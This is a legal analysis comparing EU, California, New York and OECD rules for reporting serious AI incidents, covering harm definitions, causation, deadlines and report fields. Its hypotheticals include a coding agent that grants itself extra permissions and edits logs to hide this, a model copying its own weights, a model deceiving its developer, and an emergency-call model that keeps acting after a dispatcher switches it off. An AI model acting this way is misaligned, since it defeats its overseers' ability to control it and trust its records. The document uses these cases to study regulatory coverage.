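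Governor Hochul complained that the 2025 bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendment brought the law closer to California's. New York now uses essentially the same definition of a critical safety incident as California, as does Illinois, according to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026).

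The California and New York definitions of catastrophic risk may still differ slightly. In California, a model that evades its developer's or user's control meets the conduct part of the definition. In New York, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the evasion must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". This makes the definition circular, but it may be meant to exclude trivial cases, such as a chatbot that keeps writing after a user tells it to stop. The same summary omits extortion from the list of crimes, though it may only be abbreviating the statute.

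### How the AI has to be connected to the harm

Both the AI Act and the OECD cover harm that an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to. Including indirect harm matters because people are often hurt only after someone acts on a system's output. In the European Commission's examples, a doctor makes the wrong diagnosis after an AI system misreads a scan, and a lender refuses a loan after a system wrongly flags the applicant as unreliable.

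The draft guidance limits this to cases where the harm would probably not have occurred without the incident or malfunction, the system was in use for its intended purpose or in a reasonably foreseeable misuse, and the cause was not an unexpected user error. The rule therefore covers a doctor who trusts a wrong output, but probably not one who misreads a correct output. It is harder to say whether it covers a doctor who ignores a clear warning that the tool doesn't work on children. A provider would call that error unexpected, but staff in busy hospitals ignore warnings often enough that an authority could call it foreseeable.

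The Commission's draft describes an "incident" as a deviation in performance that nobody planned or programmed. This would exclude a lending model that uses postcodes as its developer intended and discriminates as a result. But the draft elsewhere gives such a model as an example of a serious incident, so the Commission cannot mean the description strictly.

California uses narrower causal language. A loss of control is reportable only if it is "causing" death or injury, and tampering with model weights only if it results in death or injury. For catastrophic risk, the model must "materially contribute" to the harm. This would probably exclude cases where the model gave an attacker minor help that he could easily have done without.

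Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, how sure a provider must be about the cause depends on whether someone has died. The usual standard is an established causal link or the "reasonable likelihood" of one. After a death, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a causal relationship. Suppose a system that ranks emergency calls puts a caller too low, and the provider thinks there is a one-in-three chance that this made a difference. The provider should report if the caller dies, because it suspects a causal link. If the caller survives with serious injuries, it could argue that one in three isn't a reasonable likelihood.

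The Code of Practice uses suspicion more widely. According to act legal, "reasonable suspicion" of a causal link is enough for disruptions of critical infrastructure as well as for deaths. In New York, a developer must report once it determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learns enough to establish a "reasonable belief" that one has, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. California's statute refers only to "discovering" an incident, so a developer there has a better argument for waiting until it is sure.

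### How much harm is enough in the EU

DLA Piper (2025) notes that industry has criticised the AI Act for leaving many terms in its definition undefined or vague. The European Commission tries to clarify them in its draft guidance, with mixed results.

Its reading of "irreversible" is strict. Examples include damage that requires rebuilding physical infrastructure, contamination of water or soil, and the loss of a power substation that would take years to replace. Data loss is also irreversible if, for example, an AI system corrupts a hospital's patient records and no usable backup exists, even though every machine still works.

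Under the draft guidance, property damage is serious if the property can no longer serve its intended purpose, and the damage "should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price". Damage to a delivery van that cost €30,000 would have to exceed €1,500 and also leave the van unusable, so a €1,600 scratch along its side would not count.

A percentage threshold works badly for both cheap and expensive property. A smashed €200 phone passes the test easily, while a €40 million ship could suffer €1.9 million of damage and fail it. The Commission also lists factors such as the effect on people's livelihoods and whether the damage is permanent, which should exclude most broken phones, but it doesn't explain how to weigh them against the 5% threshold. The test also requires a purchase price, which a company's own database or a painting given to a museum doesn't have.

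The Commission's reading of the fundamental rights provision is more contentious. The AI Act uses the word "serious" for harm to health, property and the environment and for disruption of infrastructure, but not for infringements of fundamental rights. On a literal reading, a hiring tool that unlawfully rejected one woman because of her sex would have caused a serious incident. To exclude such cases, the Commission would require that an infringement "significantly interfere" with Charter rights "on a large scale". It argues that the Act requires reports of serious incidents, and that without this threshold authorities would receive information that required no action.

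The filter is sensible, but the Commission's version seems too strong. The word "significantly" would already exclude minor cases, and requiring a large scale as well excludes cases that are grave but rare. If a facial recognition system wrongly identified a man as a murder suspect and he spent three months in prison, an authority would surely want to know, but the case would not qualify because it affected only one person.

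The OECD's definition of a serious incident requires a "serious violation" of human rights or a "serious breach" of legal duties, but it doesn't require that many people be affected. EU legislators could have used similar words in their clause, and a court might conclude that they left out "serious" deliberately. A provider that relied on the large-scale test would therefore be taking a risk.

### Sectors that report only fundamental-rights cases

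Under two exemptions, some providers have to report only infringements of fundamental rights. Article 73(9) covers stand-alone high-risk systems whose providers have equivalent duties under EU law, and Article 73(10) covers medical devices and their safety components.

The aim seems to be avoiding duplicate reports without losing information. Medical device and financial regulators already receive reports of injuries and system failures, but those reports may not show that a device or a loan model works worse for one ethnic group.

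The European Commission gives examples of what would still be reportable:

- An electricity company's system uses a stand-in for household income to decide where to cut power, so poor areas lose it more often.
- A system for replacing water pipes puts some ethnic groups' neighbourhoods last.
- An insurer's tool infers genetic conditions from pharmacy purchases and raises those customers' premiums without their consent.

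In all three, the equipment could be working perfectly from an engineer's point of view.

The boundary between rights infringements and physical harm depends on reading "fundamental rights" narrowly. The Charter also protects the right to life, so one could argue that a fatal error by a medical device infringes a duty meant to protect a fundamental right. The exemption for medical devices would then exempt very little. This is a good reason to keep the two separate, though it doesn't justify the large-scale test.

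Article 73 does not cover some products that already have their own safety frameworks. The Commission's list of these includes motor vehicles, aviation and marine equipment. A fatal crash caused by an AI braking system, for example, would not be reported under Article 73. Using Article 73 reports to count deaths from AI in the EU would therefore miss most of those that happen on the roads and in hospitals.

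### Whether a cybersecurity breach is a serious incident

None of these sector exemptions applies to reports about general-purpose models with systemic risk. The EU presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations can therefore be subject to a reporting duty in the EU but not in either state. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) state that providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025.

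The AI Act requires providers to report "serious incidents" with these models, but Article 3(49) defines the term only for AI systems. The AI Office's guidelines apply the same four groups of harm to models. The office also considers serious cybersecurity breaches of the model or its physical infrastructure to be covered, including cyberattacks, theft of the model's weights, and a model copying its own weights elsewhere. The Code of Practice sets a separate deadline for these breaches, although the definition in Article 3(49) does not mention them.

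The AI Office's reason is that a breach can affect two other duties in Article 55, which are to assess and reduce systemic risks and to protect the model against attack. This is partly persuasive, because a provider whose model is running on a thief's server can't monitor its use, improve its safeguards or switch it off. By the time the theft led to one of the four harms, a report would be much less useful.

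A breach may not count as a serious incident, because the Act defines one by its consequences and a breach may have none of those listed. Fischer and Presta raise this objection about the attack by OpenAI's agents on the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026. They write that the attack arguably met none of the four tests and that the Commission's guidelines aren't binding. One could add that the legislators attached no reporting requirement to the separate cybersecurity duty in Article 55. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Hugging Face attack was reportable, but that future incidents may not be.

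The European Commission's reading makes good policy, but the objectors have the better argument on the text. The Commission accepts that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but says it will enforce the Act according to its own interpretation. A provider that did not report a breach would therefore have to be ready to defend that decision in court.

Companies that have signed the Code have less reason to try. The Commission says it will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, and a signatory that didn't report a serious breach would break its commitment however the Act is interpreted. The dispute matters more for non-signatories such as Meta.

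The guidelines are also unclear about whether providers must report attacks *by* a model. "Cyberattacks" appears in a list of breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure", which most naturally describes attacks on the provider. If a model breaks into another company's servers, its own weights and data centre may be untouched. But the break-in is strong evidence of a systemic risk, and such evidence is one of the AI Office's two reasons for including breaches. The Commission could settle this by adding a sentence to the guidelines.

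### Five invented events

Five hypothetical events show how much the definitions differ. In each one, the postponed EU rules already apply and the model involved is above every compute threshold.

- **Stolen weights:** thieves copy a frontier model's weights from its developer, but nobody has used the copy.
- **Discriminatory lending:** a bank's credit-scoring system unlawfully rejects 6,000 applicants from mostly minority neighbourhoods.
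- **Deceived monitors:** during everyday work inside the company that developed it, a coding agent gives itself extra permissions and edits the logs to hide this.
- **Reversible outage:** a grid-control system wrongly cuts off a region for nine hours. Businesses lose €400 million, but nobody is hurt and no equipment needs replacing.
- **Wrong diagnosis:** an AI medical device misses a stroke on a scan, the doctor sends the patient home, and the patient dies.

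The second column covers the company that provides the AI system, and the third covers the provider of the model inside it.

| Event | Article 73 | General-purpose model rules | California and New York | OECD category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | No | Yes, on the Commission's disputed reading | No | Hazard |
| Discriminatory lending | Yes | Yes | No | Serious incident |
| Deceived monitors | No | Probably not | Yes, if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Hazard |
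| Reversible outage | Probably not | Probably not | No | Incident |
| Wrong diagnosis | No | Yes | Probably not | Serious incident |

Of these events, a developer might have to report only one in California or New York, in which an agent gained extra permissions and falsified logs. The EU rules probably don't cover that event. Even in the two states, the developer could argue that the agent's actions, though alarming, don't demonstrate a greater risk of killing more than 50 people. The EU rules would cover the event if the agent also copied its own weights to an outside server, because the AI Office counts that as a cybersecurity breach.

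Under the draft guidance, harm to property depends on whether the property remains usable. The theft of the weights does not qualify, because the developer still has its own copy, which works as well as before. In California and New York, the theft becomes reportable if it results in someone's injury, which could happen years later.

The outage is reversible, so it doesn't meet the AI Act's infrastructure test. It may meet the property test, because food that spoils in thousands of freezers can no longer serve its purpose and has lost far more than 5% of its price. Even then, the Commission probably wouldn't expect an Article 73 report, because it thinks providers of AI for critical infrastructure need to report only infringements of fundamental rights. That exemption wouldn't cover the provider of the underlying model, which would have to argue that spoiled food isn't serious harm.

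The maker of the diagnostic device reports the death under medical-device law instead of Article 73. The provider of the model inside the device has no such exemption, so it must report the death to the AI Office if its model's error led to it, even indirectly. In California, reporting depends on whether a wrong answer is a "loss of control". The statute doesn't define the phrase, but a model that does what its user asks and gets it wrong is probably still under control.

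## When reports are due

Time limits for an ordinary incident report range from two days, in the EU, to 15 days, in both the EU and California. The table gives the limits in the legal texts as of late 2026. The Code report's limits come from Measure 9.3 in *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a copy of the chapter.

| Instrument | Limit | What it applies to | Clock start |
|---|---|---|---|
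| Article 73 form | 2 days | Critical infrastructure; widespread infringements | Provider or, "where applicable", deployer becomes aware of the incident |
| | 10 days | Deaths | Same |
| | 15 days | Other serious incidents | Same |
| Code report | 2 days | Critical infrastructure | Provider becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| | 5 days | Serious cybersecurity breaches | Same |
| | 10 days | Deaths | Same |
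| | 15 days | Other serious incidents | Same |
| | Every 4 weeks | Updates on unresolved incidents | Initial report |
| | 60 days | Final report | Incident is resolved |
| California report | 15 days | Critical safety incidents | Developer discovers the incident |
| | 24 hours | Warning of imminent danger to life | Developer discovers the danger |
| New York report | 72 hours | Critical safety incidents | Developer determines that one has occurred, or learns enough for a reasonable belief |
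| | 24 hours | Warning of imminent danger to life | Developer discovers the danger |
| OECD framework | None | | |

The Article 73 limits are maximums. The EU AI Act requires providers to report immediately once they have found a likely causal link, and the reporting period must take account of the incident's severity. A provider that always waited until the fifteenth day could therefore break the law even while meeting the limit.

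The Code's limits apply only to companies that have signed it. For other providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act requires a report "without undue delay" but sets no deadline in days. The AI Office will probably use the Code's limits as a guide for these providers too. Signatories can report late "in exceptional circumstances", which the Code doesn't define. A cyberattack that shut down the provider's network might qualify, but a staff shortage during the holidays probably wouldn't.

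New York's 72-hour limit was a political compromise. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Governor Hochul had proposed California's 15-day limit and wanted developers to report only incidents that had definitely happened. Legislative leaders persuaded her to accept 72 hours and the reasonable-belief test.

### What starts the clock

Under Article 73, the reporting deadline runs from when the provider becomes aware of the serious incident. Providers must report as soon as a link between the AI system and the harm is reasonably likely or, after a death, as soon as they suspect one. A provider therefore has only a weak argument that it isn't aware of a serious incident until it has proved the link, even though a serious incident includes both a problem with the system and the harm it led to.

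The Code's deadlines run from when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement, which is easier to establish than causation. If a provider learns from its logs that a model gave a patient medical advice, it knows the model was involved in her treatment, whether or not the advice harmed her. The provider has to report if it establishes the causal link or suspects one "with reasonable likelihood". act legal's summary mentions suspicion only for infrastructure and deaths, but the Code's wording applies it to all four groups of incidents.

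If the clock starts when a provider learns that its model was involved, the deadline can pass before anyone suspects that the model contributed to the harm. Suppose a provider learns on 1 June that a patient who died had taken advice from its model, but nobody has any reason to blame the advice until 20 June. On a literal reading, the ten days ended on 11 June. The AI Office should count from 20 June instead, or accept that the circumstances were exceptional.

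California's statute does not define "discovering". Route Fifty reads it as covering only incidents that have definitely taken place, and a developer's lawyers would probably do the same. But a developer can discover an incident before classifying it. If engineers know that they lost control of a model and that someone was hurt as a result, the 15 days have arguably started, even if the lawyers need another week to decide that it was a critical safety incident.

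New York leaves less room for this argument. Its clock can start in either of two ways. The second is a reasonable-belief test, which depends on the facts the developer has learned, not on whether it has drawn the obvious conclusion from them. The clock must run from the earlier start, because otherwise a developer could ignore the reasonable-belief test by putting off its determination. But the New York State Senate bill joins the two with "or" and doesn't add "whichever is earlier", so a developer might try to count from the later one.

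None of these texts specifies whose knowledge counts as the company's. An engineer may understand an incident two days before anyone in the legal department hears of it. Those two days matter little under a 15-day limit but take up most of New York's 72 hours.

### Who receives the 24-hour warning

California's statute, as reproduced by AGORA, requires the developer to give the 24-hour warning to "an authority" appropriate to the incident, which can be any law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction. That might be Cal OES, but it doesn't have to be. If a model has injured people by releasing a toxic gas that is still leaking, the local fire department would be a sensible choice, and Cal OES could learn of the emergency two weeks later. New York's law uses the same words, so its office might not hear within 24 hours either.

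In California, a warning probably doesn't replace the 15-day report, even though the 15-day rule is "subject to" the rule on warnings. The warning can go to a different agency and doesn't have to include the four items that Cal OES collects, so a developer should send both.

The duty to warn is also limited to cases where a critical safety incident has already occurred. Three of the four kinds of incident require that someone or something has already suffered harm. The fourth, in which a model deceives its developer, can be a critical safety incident before the model has harmed anyone. Suppose thieves steal a model's weights, and the developer finds messages in which they plan to use the model against a hospital the next morning. Because nobody has been hurt yet, the theft is not a critical safety incident and the 24-hour rule doesn't apply. Any responsible company would call the police,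 but these two provisions wouldn't require it to.

The 24-hour deadline seems to run from when the developer discovers the danger, not from when it discovers the incident. If a developer learns ten days after an incident that more people are about to be hurt, it would have 24 hours from then to report.

### When a customer finds out first

Deployers of an AI system, such as employers, hospitals and emergency services, will often notice a problem before the provider that sold it to them. Article 26 of the AI Act requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authorities. The European Commission's draft guidance would give the deployer 24 hours to do this. If the provider did not answer within another 24 hours, the deployer would take over the provider's duties.

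Article 73's phrase "or, where applicable, the deployer" leaves unclear whether the provider's deadline starts running when only the deployer knows about the incident. If a hospital learns of an incident, a broad reading starts the deadline for the company that made its software, but on a narrow reading the hospital's knowledge matters only when the hospital has to file the report itself.

The narrow reading seems better. Article 73(5) uses the same phrase for who may submit an incomplete first report, and there it can only mean a deployer that is doing the reporting. The broad reading would also be harsh on a provider whose customer said nothing for three weeks, since the deadline would pass before the provider knew of the incident. The draft guidance is inconsistent. Its summary of the limits mentions only the provider's awareness, but its passage on irreversible disruptions refers to the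 "provider/deployer".

Even under the narrow reading, operators of critical infrastructure could miss their two-day limit. The draft allows a grid operator to take 24 hours to contact the provider and then wait 24 hours for an answer. By the time the duty to report passed to the operator, its two days would be over. Operators should therefore start writing the report while they wait.

### First reports, updates and final reports

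The short EU deadlines are realistic only because Article 73 allows an incomplete first report where this is necessary for timely reporting. The complete report has no deadline, although the provider must investigate without delay. Under the draft guidance, the provider would also have to respond to the authorities within 24 hours, which could be demanding if the question were difficult or arrived just before a weekend.

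EU authorities have deadlines too. A market surveillance authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report, and national authorities must notify the Commission of any serious incident immediately. If the first report is incomplete, the authority may still know very little after seven days, so the appropriate measure will sometimes be to ask for more information. The state laws require officials to review developers' reports but set no deadline.

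The Code has the most detailed schedule. While an incident is unresolved, the provider sends an intermediate report at least every four weeks, presumably even if it has learned nothing new. The final report is due within 60 days of the incident being "resolved", meaning the provider has adopted measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks.

This definition gives the provider a lot of control over the final deadline. An incident can stay open for two years if the provider keeps working on its safeguards, although the AI Office would receive about 26 updates in that time. A provider can also resolve an incident without understanding it, for example by withdrawing the model. It would then have 60 days to finish the root cause analysis, or to explain what it still doesn't know.

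California and New York set no deadlines after the first report, because amendments there are voluntary.

### Altering a system before authorities know

Article 73(6) requires a provider to notify the authorities before it alters the system, because the change may destroy evidence of what went wrong. The provider does not need their permission, so it can fix a dangerous fault without waiting for a reply.

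Taken literally, the rule covers only alterations made as part of an investigation, and an urgent repair may not count as one. In its draft guidance, the European Commission reads the rule more broadly, to cover any change that could hinder the assessment, such as replacing hardware, changing a configuration or disabling monitoring tools. Automatic deletion is a similar risk. If a company's servers erase logs after 14 days, it should turn off the deletion as soon as it suspects an incident.

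It is also unclear when the rule begins, because Article 73(6) opens with the words "Following the reporting of a serious incident". A provider that installed a fix on day three and reported on day ten could argue that the rule didn't yet apply. An authority would probably reject this argument, since the evidence is just as useful before the report as after it. The simplest solution is to send an incomplete first report that mentions the planned fix, save a copy of the old version, and then install the fix.

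The Code requires signatories to keep their documentation of an incident for five years, but Commitment 9 doesn't stop them from retraining or deleting the model version that caused it. The reporting sections of the California and New York laws don't mention preserving evidence.

### A death in Lyon, with dates

Take again the San Francisco company that builds an emergency-call system on its own frontier model, and suppose that it sells the system to both Lyon and New York City. In 2028, events unfold as follows:

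- **1 March:** engineers notice that the model sometimes keeps moving calls down the queue after a dispatcher has switched it off.
- **2 March:** a caller in Lyon dies after waiting 40 minutes for an ambulance.
- **4 March:** the company hears about the death and suspects that the model delayed the call.
- **20 March:** the logs confirm it.

In this example, the company has signed the Code, the model has systemic risk, and both states would treat the event as a loss of control. The weakness found on 1 March doesn't start any reporting period, because it hasn't yet harmed anyone. The table shows when each report is due if the period starts on one of the two later dates. Day one is the day after the period starts, and the due dates aren't adjusted for any rules that move deadlines at weekends.

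| Report | Limit | Clock starts 4 March | Clock starts 20 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 73 form | 10 days | 14 March | 30 March |
| Code report | 10 days | 14 March | 30 March |
| California report | 15 days | 19 March | 4 April |
| New York report | 72 hours | 7 March | 23 March |

The choice of start date moves every deadline by 16 days, which is more than the widest gap between limits in the table, the 12 days between New York's and California's.

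For the two EU reports, the company should count from 4 March. Because someone has died, under Article 73 it must report as soon as it suspects a link, and no later than 14 March. The Code's deadline is also 14 March if the suspicion is reasonably likely to be right.

In New York, the deadline depends on what the company knew on 4 March. If it had already seen that the call dropped down the queue after the dispatcher took over, it probably had enough for a reasonable belief, which would make its report due on 7 March. If it had only a newspaper story and a suspicion, it could wait for the logs and report by 23 March. That would be nine days after the EU's deadline, although New York's limit is a week shorter. The company's argument for counting from 20 March is strongest in California, where its report would then be due on 4 April.

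If the caller had survived with serious injuries, the EU limit would have been 15 days, ending on 19 March. If Lyon's emergency service had recognised the problem on 2 March, the broad reading of Article 73 would bring the deadline forward to 12 March. If the company realised on 4 March that callers in New York City were in imminent danger, it would have until the same time on 5 March to warn an authority there, assuming it had by then discovered a critical safety incident.

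If a company files its first report on 14 March, the Code requires the first update by 11 April. If the company resolves the incident on 2 May, it doesn't need to send the update due on 9 May, and its final report is due by 1 July.

Suppose the company files all four reports on 22 March and gives 2 March as the date of the incident. If the clock started on 4 March, the New York report is 15 days late, the California report is three days late and the Code report is eight days late. If it started on 20 March, the New York report is one day early, the California report is 13 days early and the Code report is on time. Neither state could tell which from the four items, because the only date among them is 2 March. The AI Office couldn't tell either, because the nine items in the Code report don't include the date of awareness.

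The Article 73 form would do better, because it has a field for the date of detection. If the company entered 4 March, the authority would see that the report was late. But the form has no field for the date of suspicion, so the authority couldn't tell whether a company that filed on 14 March had reported as soon as it suspected a link or had waited ten days.

To check when a company first knew about an incident, an authority would need the company's internal messages and meeting notes. The AI Office can demand documents, and a provider under Article 73 has to cooperate with the investigation. The reporting section of California's law gives Cal OES no express power to ask when the developer first knew.

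## The fields side by side

The tables below compare 21 fields across five instruments. Only three fields appear in all five: the date of the incident, a description of it and the kind of harm. Nine appear in just one instrument. Among these is the detection date, which an authority needs to check a deadline and which only the Article 73 form includes.

### The counting rule

The tables compare each instrument with one reference question per row and grade the match as exact, partial, free text only or absent. These grades work well for two forms, but comparing all five instruments with one another would take ten comparisons for every field.

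An instrument gets an "exact" grade if someone could copy the answer to that question into one of its fields unchanged. It gets a "partial" grade if its field covers only part of the question or a slightly different question. "Free text" and "absent" mean the same as before.

A field is "present" in an instrument if its grade is exact or partial. Anyone repeating the count also needs rules for the borderline cases:

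1. The texts are the draft Article 73 form, the nine items in Measure 9.2 of the Code, the four items in each state's statute, and the 29 OECD criteria.
2. If an item names several things, each counts as a field. The Code's root-cause item mentions failed safeguards, so the Code has a field for them.
3. An open question about the incident covers what happened, where, to whom, why and with which AI. It doesn't cover what the company noticed, did or filed afterwards.
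4. Boxes for general comments don't count, because they could hold anything.
5. Optional fields count.

Two instruments graded exact in the same row both contain an answer to the reference question, but the answers may not be interchangeable. For example, the Article 73 form and the OECD criteria both list harms, but the lists differ.

The first rule leaves out any administrative fields that the Commission's template for the Code report or the states' portals may add.

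### The report itself

| Field and reference question | Article 73 form | Code report | California | New York | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporter: who is submitting this, and in what role? | Exact | Absent | Absent | Absent | Exact |
| Recipient: which authority is it for? | Exact | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Report stage: is it a first, follow-up or final report? | Exact | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
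| Other reports: which other authorities know? | Exact | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

Some of these gaps are less serious than they look. California's reports all go to Cal OES, so a recipient field would add nothing. The Code template and both state portals almost certainly have a place for the company's name, in which case all five instruments would have a reporter field instead of two.

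The missing stage field could cause more trouble, because neither state list has a field that distinguishes an amended report from the original.

The lack of a field for other reports is the most awkward gap, because a company that files four reports on one event can list the others in only one of them. New York has a partial substitute for this field. If the state accepts a federal reporting standard in place of its own, a developer using that standard must send New York copies of its federal reports when it files them, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. The California section reproduced by Counsel Stack lets Cal OES accept a federal standard but has no rule about copies, so Cal OES might never see a report that New York receives.

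### When, where and which AI

| Field and reference question | Article 73 form | Code report | California | New York | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident dates: when did it start and end? | Exact | Exact | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Detection date: when did someone notice it? | Exact | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Place: in which countries did it happen? | Partial | Free text | Free text | Free text | Exact |
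| AI system: what are its name and version? | Exact | Free text | Free text | Free text | Exact |
| AI model: which model was involved? | Free text | Exact | Free text | Free text | Free text |
| Internal use: was the developer using its own model? | Free text | Free text | Exact | Exact | Free text |

The Article 73 form gets a partial grade for place because it records the country only indirectly. The provider enters the name of the market surveillance authority under a heading about the country where the incident occurred, so readers can normally infer the country from the name. They can't do so if the incident affected several countries or if the report goes to the AI Office.

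Before New York's 2026 amendment, California would have been the only instrument with a field for internal use.

### What happened and to whom

| Field and reference question | Article 73 form | Code report | California | New York | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description: what happened? | Exact | Partial | Exact | Exact | Exact |
| Harm type: which kind of harm, from a list? | Exact | Partial | Partial | Partial | Exact |
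| Severity: how bad was it, on a scale? | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Exact |
| People affected: who was harmed, and how many? | Partial | Partial | Free text | Free text | Partial |
| Near misses: was there an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't? | Absent | Partial | Absent | Absent | Partial |

The Code report is much more detailed than the state reports, but it gets only a partial grade for the description. This is because it has items for the harm and for the events that led to the incident, but none for the incident as a whole. Someone using it to fill in California's form would have to combine those two items.

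The state reports get a partial grade for harm type because the four legal categories of critical safety incident describe what went wrong with the model as well as the harm.

The Code report and the OECD framework are both graded partial for near misses, but an answer from one could not be used in the other. The Code report covers a near miss only as background to a serious incident that happened. The OECD framework allows a near miss to be reported on its own, as a hazard, but has no field to connect it to a later incident.

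### Cause and response

| Field and reference question | Article 73 form | Code report | California | New York | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of events: what led up to it? | Free text | Exact | Free text | Free text | Free text |
| Root cause: why did it happen? | Exact | Exact | Free text | Free text | Partial |
| Failed safeguards: which ones failed, or did someone get around? | Free text | Exact | Free text | Free text | Free text |
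| Evidence: what supports the account? | Absent | Exact | Absent | Absent | Exact |
| Remedial action: what has the company done? | Exact | Exact | Absent | Absent | Exact |
| Recommendation: what should the authorities do? | Absent | Exact | Absent | Absent | Absent |

The Code report has all six fields. Its field for failed safeguards covers mitigations, which include governance measures as well as technical ones, according to the glossary of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*. If a company's staff were supposed to review a risky model before release and skipped the review, that would count as a failed safeguard.

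The table shows what a complete set of reports would contain. A first Code report may leave out two of the six fields, the root cause and the failed safeguards, which can be reported later. An official comparing reports in the first two weeks after an incident would find less agreement than the grades suggest.

### The counts

| Present in | Fields | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Five | Incident dates, description, harm type | 3 |
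| Four | None | 0 |
| Three | People affected, root cause, remedial action | 3 |
| Two | Reporter, place, AI system, internal use, near misses, evidence | 6 |
| One | Recipient, report stage, other reports, detection date, AI model, severity, chain of events, failed safeguards, recommendation | 9 |

The three fields in all five instruments are the first three items on the state lists. Each state list has only four items, so at most four fields could be common to all five instruments. The fourth item, internal use, is in none of the other three instruments. This is also why no field is in exactly four instruments, since such a field would have to be on both state lists.

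The Article 73 form has 13 of the 21 fields, the Code report and the OECD framework have 12 each, and each state report has four. Of the 105 grades, 31 are exact, 14 partial, 25 free text and 35 absent.

The two EU reports share only six fields, even though both come from the same Act and the Commission published both templates. Each shares more fields with the OECD framework, eight for the Code report and nine for the Article 73 form.

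Other reasonable choices would change the counts slightly:

- If California and New York count as one list, internal use is present in only one list, and the number of such fields rises from nine to ten.
- If only the OECD's mandatory criteria count, the incident dates are present in four instruments instead of five.
- If the Article 73 form's separate box for deaths counts as a severity rating, severity is present in two.

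The choice of rows affects the comparison more. The OECD has criteria for the industry, the breadth of deployment and the system's usage rights, and the Article 73 form has fields for serial and batch numbers. Most of these would appear in only one instrument, so adding rows for them would make the instruments look even less alike.

### System identity and model identity

The two EU reports identify different things: the Article 73 form identifies the system, and the Code report identifies the model. A single row for "the AI involved" would have misleadingly shown an exact match between them.

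Suppose a flaw in a general-purpose model leads a tool for marking school exams to fail 900 pupils because of their ethnic background. The company that sells the tool reports the tool's name, software version and EU database number, while the company that trained the model reports the model's version. If neither adds more in its free text, the two reports share no identifier, and an official would have to match them by date and description.

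Under the Code, one event can lead to both reports. Signatories tell companies that build on their models about channels for reporting incidents, but this is "without prejudice to" those companies' own duties under Article 73. Under Measure 10.1, signatories also keep a description of how, as far as they know, their model is integrated into AI systems, and give it to the AI Office on request. The description might help an official who has a report about the model work out which systems are at risk.

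Adding the model's name to the Article 73 form would be easier, because a company that sells an exam-marking tool normally knows whose model it pays for, while the company that trained the model may have thousands of customers and know little about what each has built.

The OECD framework has the same gap. The gap matters less in California and New York, because few companies train frontier models and an official could just phone the developer.

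### Harm in boxes and harm in words

An analyst counting deaths across the five instruments would need a different method for nearly every one. The Article 73 form has a box for death. The OECD framework separates deaths from injuries only in an optional criterion. In the Code report, a death would appear somewhere in the account of the harm. In California and New York, it would appear among the reasons the event qualifies, probably next to a phrase such as "loss of control".

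A narrative can describe harms that nobody thought to list. If thieves copy a model's weights, none of the seven specific boxes on the Article 73 form clearly fits. In a Code report, the provider can explain in two sentences what the thieves took and what they might do with it.

Measure 9.3 of the Code already sorts incidents into four groups to set reporting deadlines, so a provider must decide which group applies to know when its report is due. Including a tick-box with the same four groups would add almost no work, and the AI Office could then count the incidents in each group without reading every report.

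### Users, victims and the missing number

No instrument is graded "exact" for the people affected. Suppose an AI system that ranks emergency patients delays treatment for 12 people at one hospital, and all 12 are injured as a result. On the Article 73 form, the "estimated number of users affected" could be 12, for the patients, or 30, for the nurses who used the system. A Code report could describe the victims as "emergency patients at one hospital", which identifies the group but doesn't count it. In the OECD framework, the submitter could choose "consumer" or "general public" and then select "number of affected stakeholders", which is a category with no space to enter the number.

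A complete set of reports could therefore omit the number 12 unless someone mentioned it in free text. The omission is strange because the Commission's test for large-scale infringements of fundamental rights and California's definition of catastrophic risk both depend on numbers.

The Article 73 field would be the easiest to fix. The Commission could replace "users" with "people harmed" and lose little useful information, because an authority rarely needs to know how many nurses used a system. A second field could cover the people still at risk.

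### Why only the OECD rates severity

The four legal instruments have a reason to omit a severity scale, since their triggers already exclude most minor events. But the incidents that remain can differ widely in severity. If a robot wrecks a €40,000 car and a chemical plant's control system destroys a €40 million building, the providers of both systems would tick "harm to property" on the Article 73 form.

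The authority also has to work out the severity from the description before it can judge whether a Code report was detailed enough or whether an Article 73 report was filed soon enough.

The OECD's scale wouldn't solve this problem, because "serious incident" is only one step on it. Almost every report under Article 73 would get the same rating, apart from a few disasters. A useful scale for the EU would distinguish between serious incidents. The OECD has also used more than one scale. When Perset and colleagues described its news database, the database rated severity as hazard, injury or death, and mostly for physical harm.

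### Fields with no counterpart

The fields that appear in only one instrument mostly reflect the intended purpose of its reports. Four fields appear only in the Article 73 form: the recipient, the report stage, other reports and the detection date. These are all useful for managing a case. The fields that appear only in the Code report are the model, the chain of events, the failed safeguards and the recommendation, which are more useful for investigating one.

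The recommendation is the field most likely to be lost when someone copies information from one report to another. A provider might recommend in its Code report that the AI Office warn other companies about a new way around safeguards, but California's list has no obvious place for that advice. The provider could add it to the statement describing the incident, but the statute doesn't require this, so Cal OES might receive an accurate account of the attack without the most urgent point.

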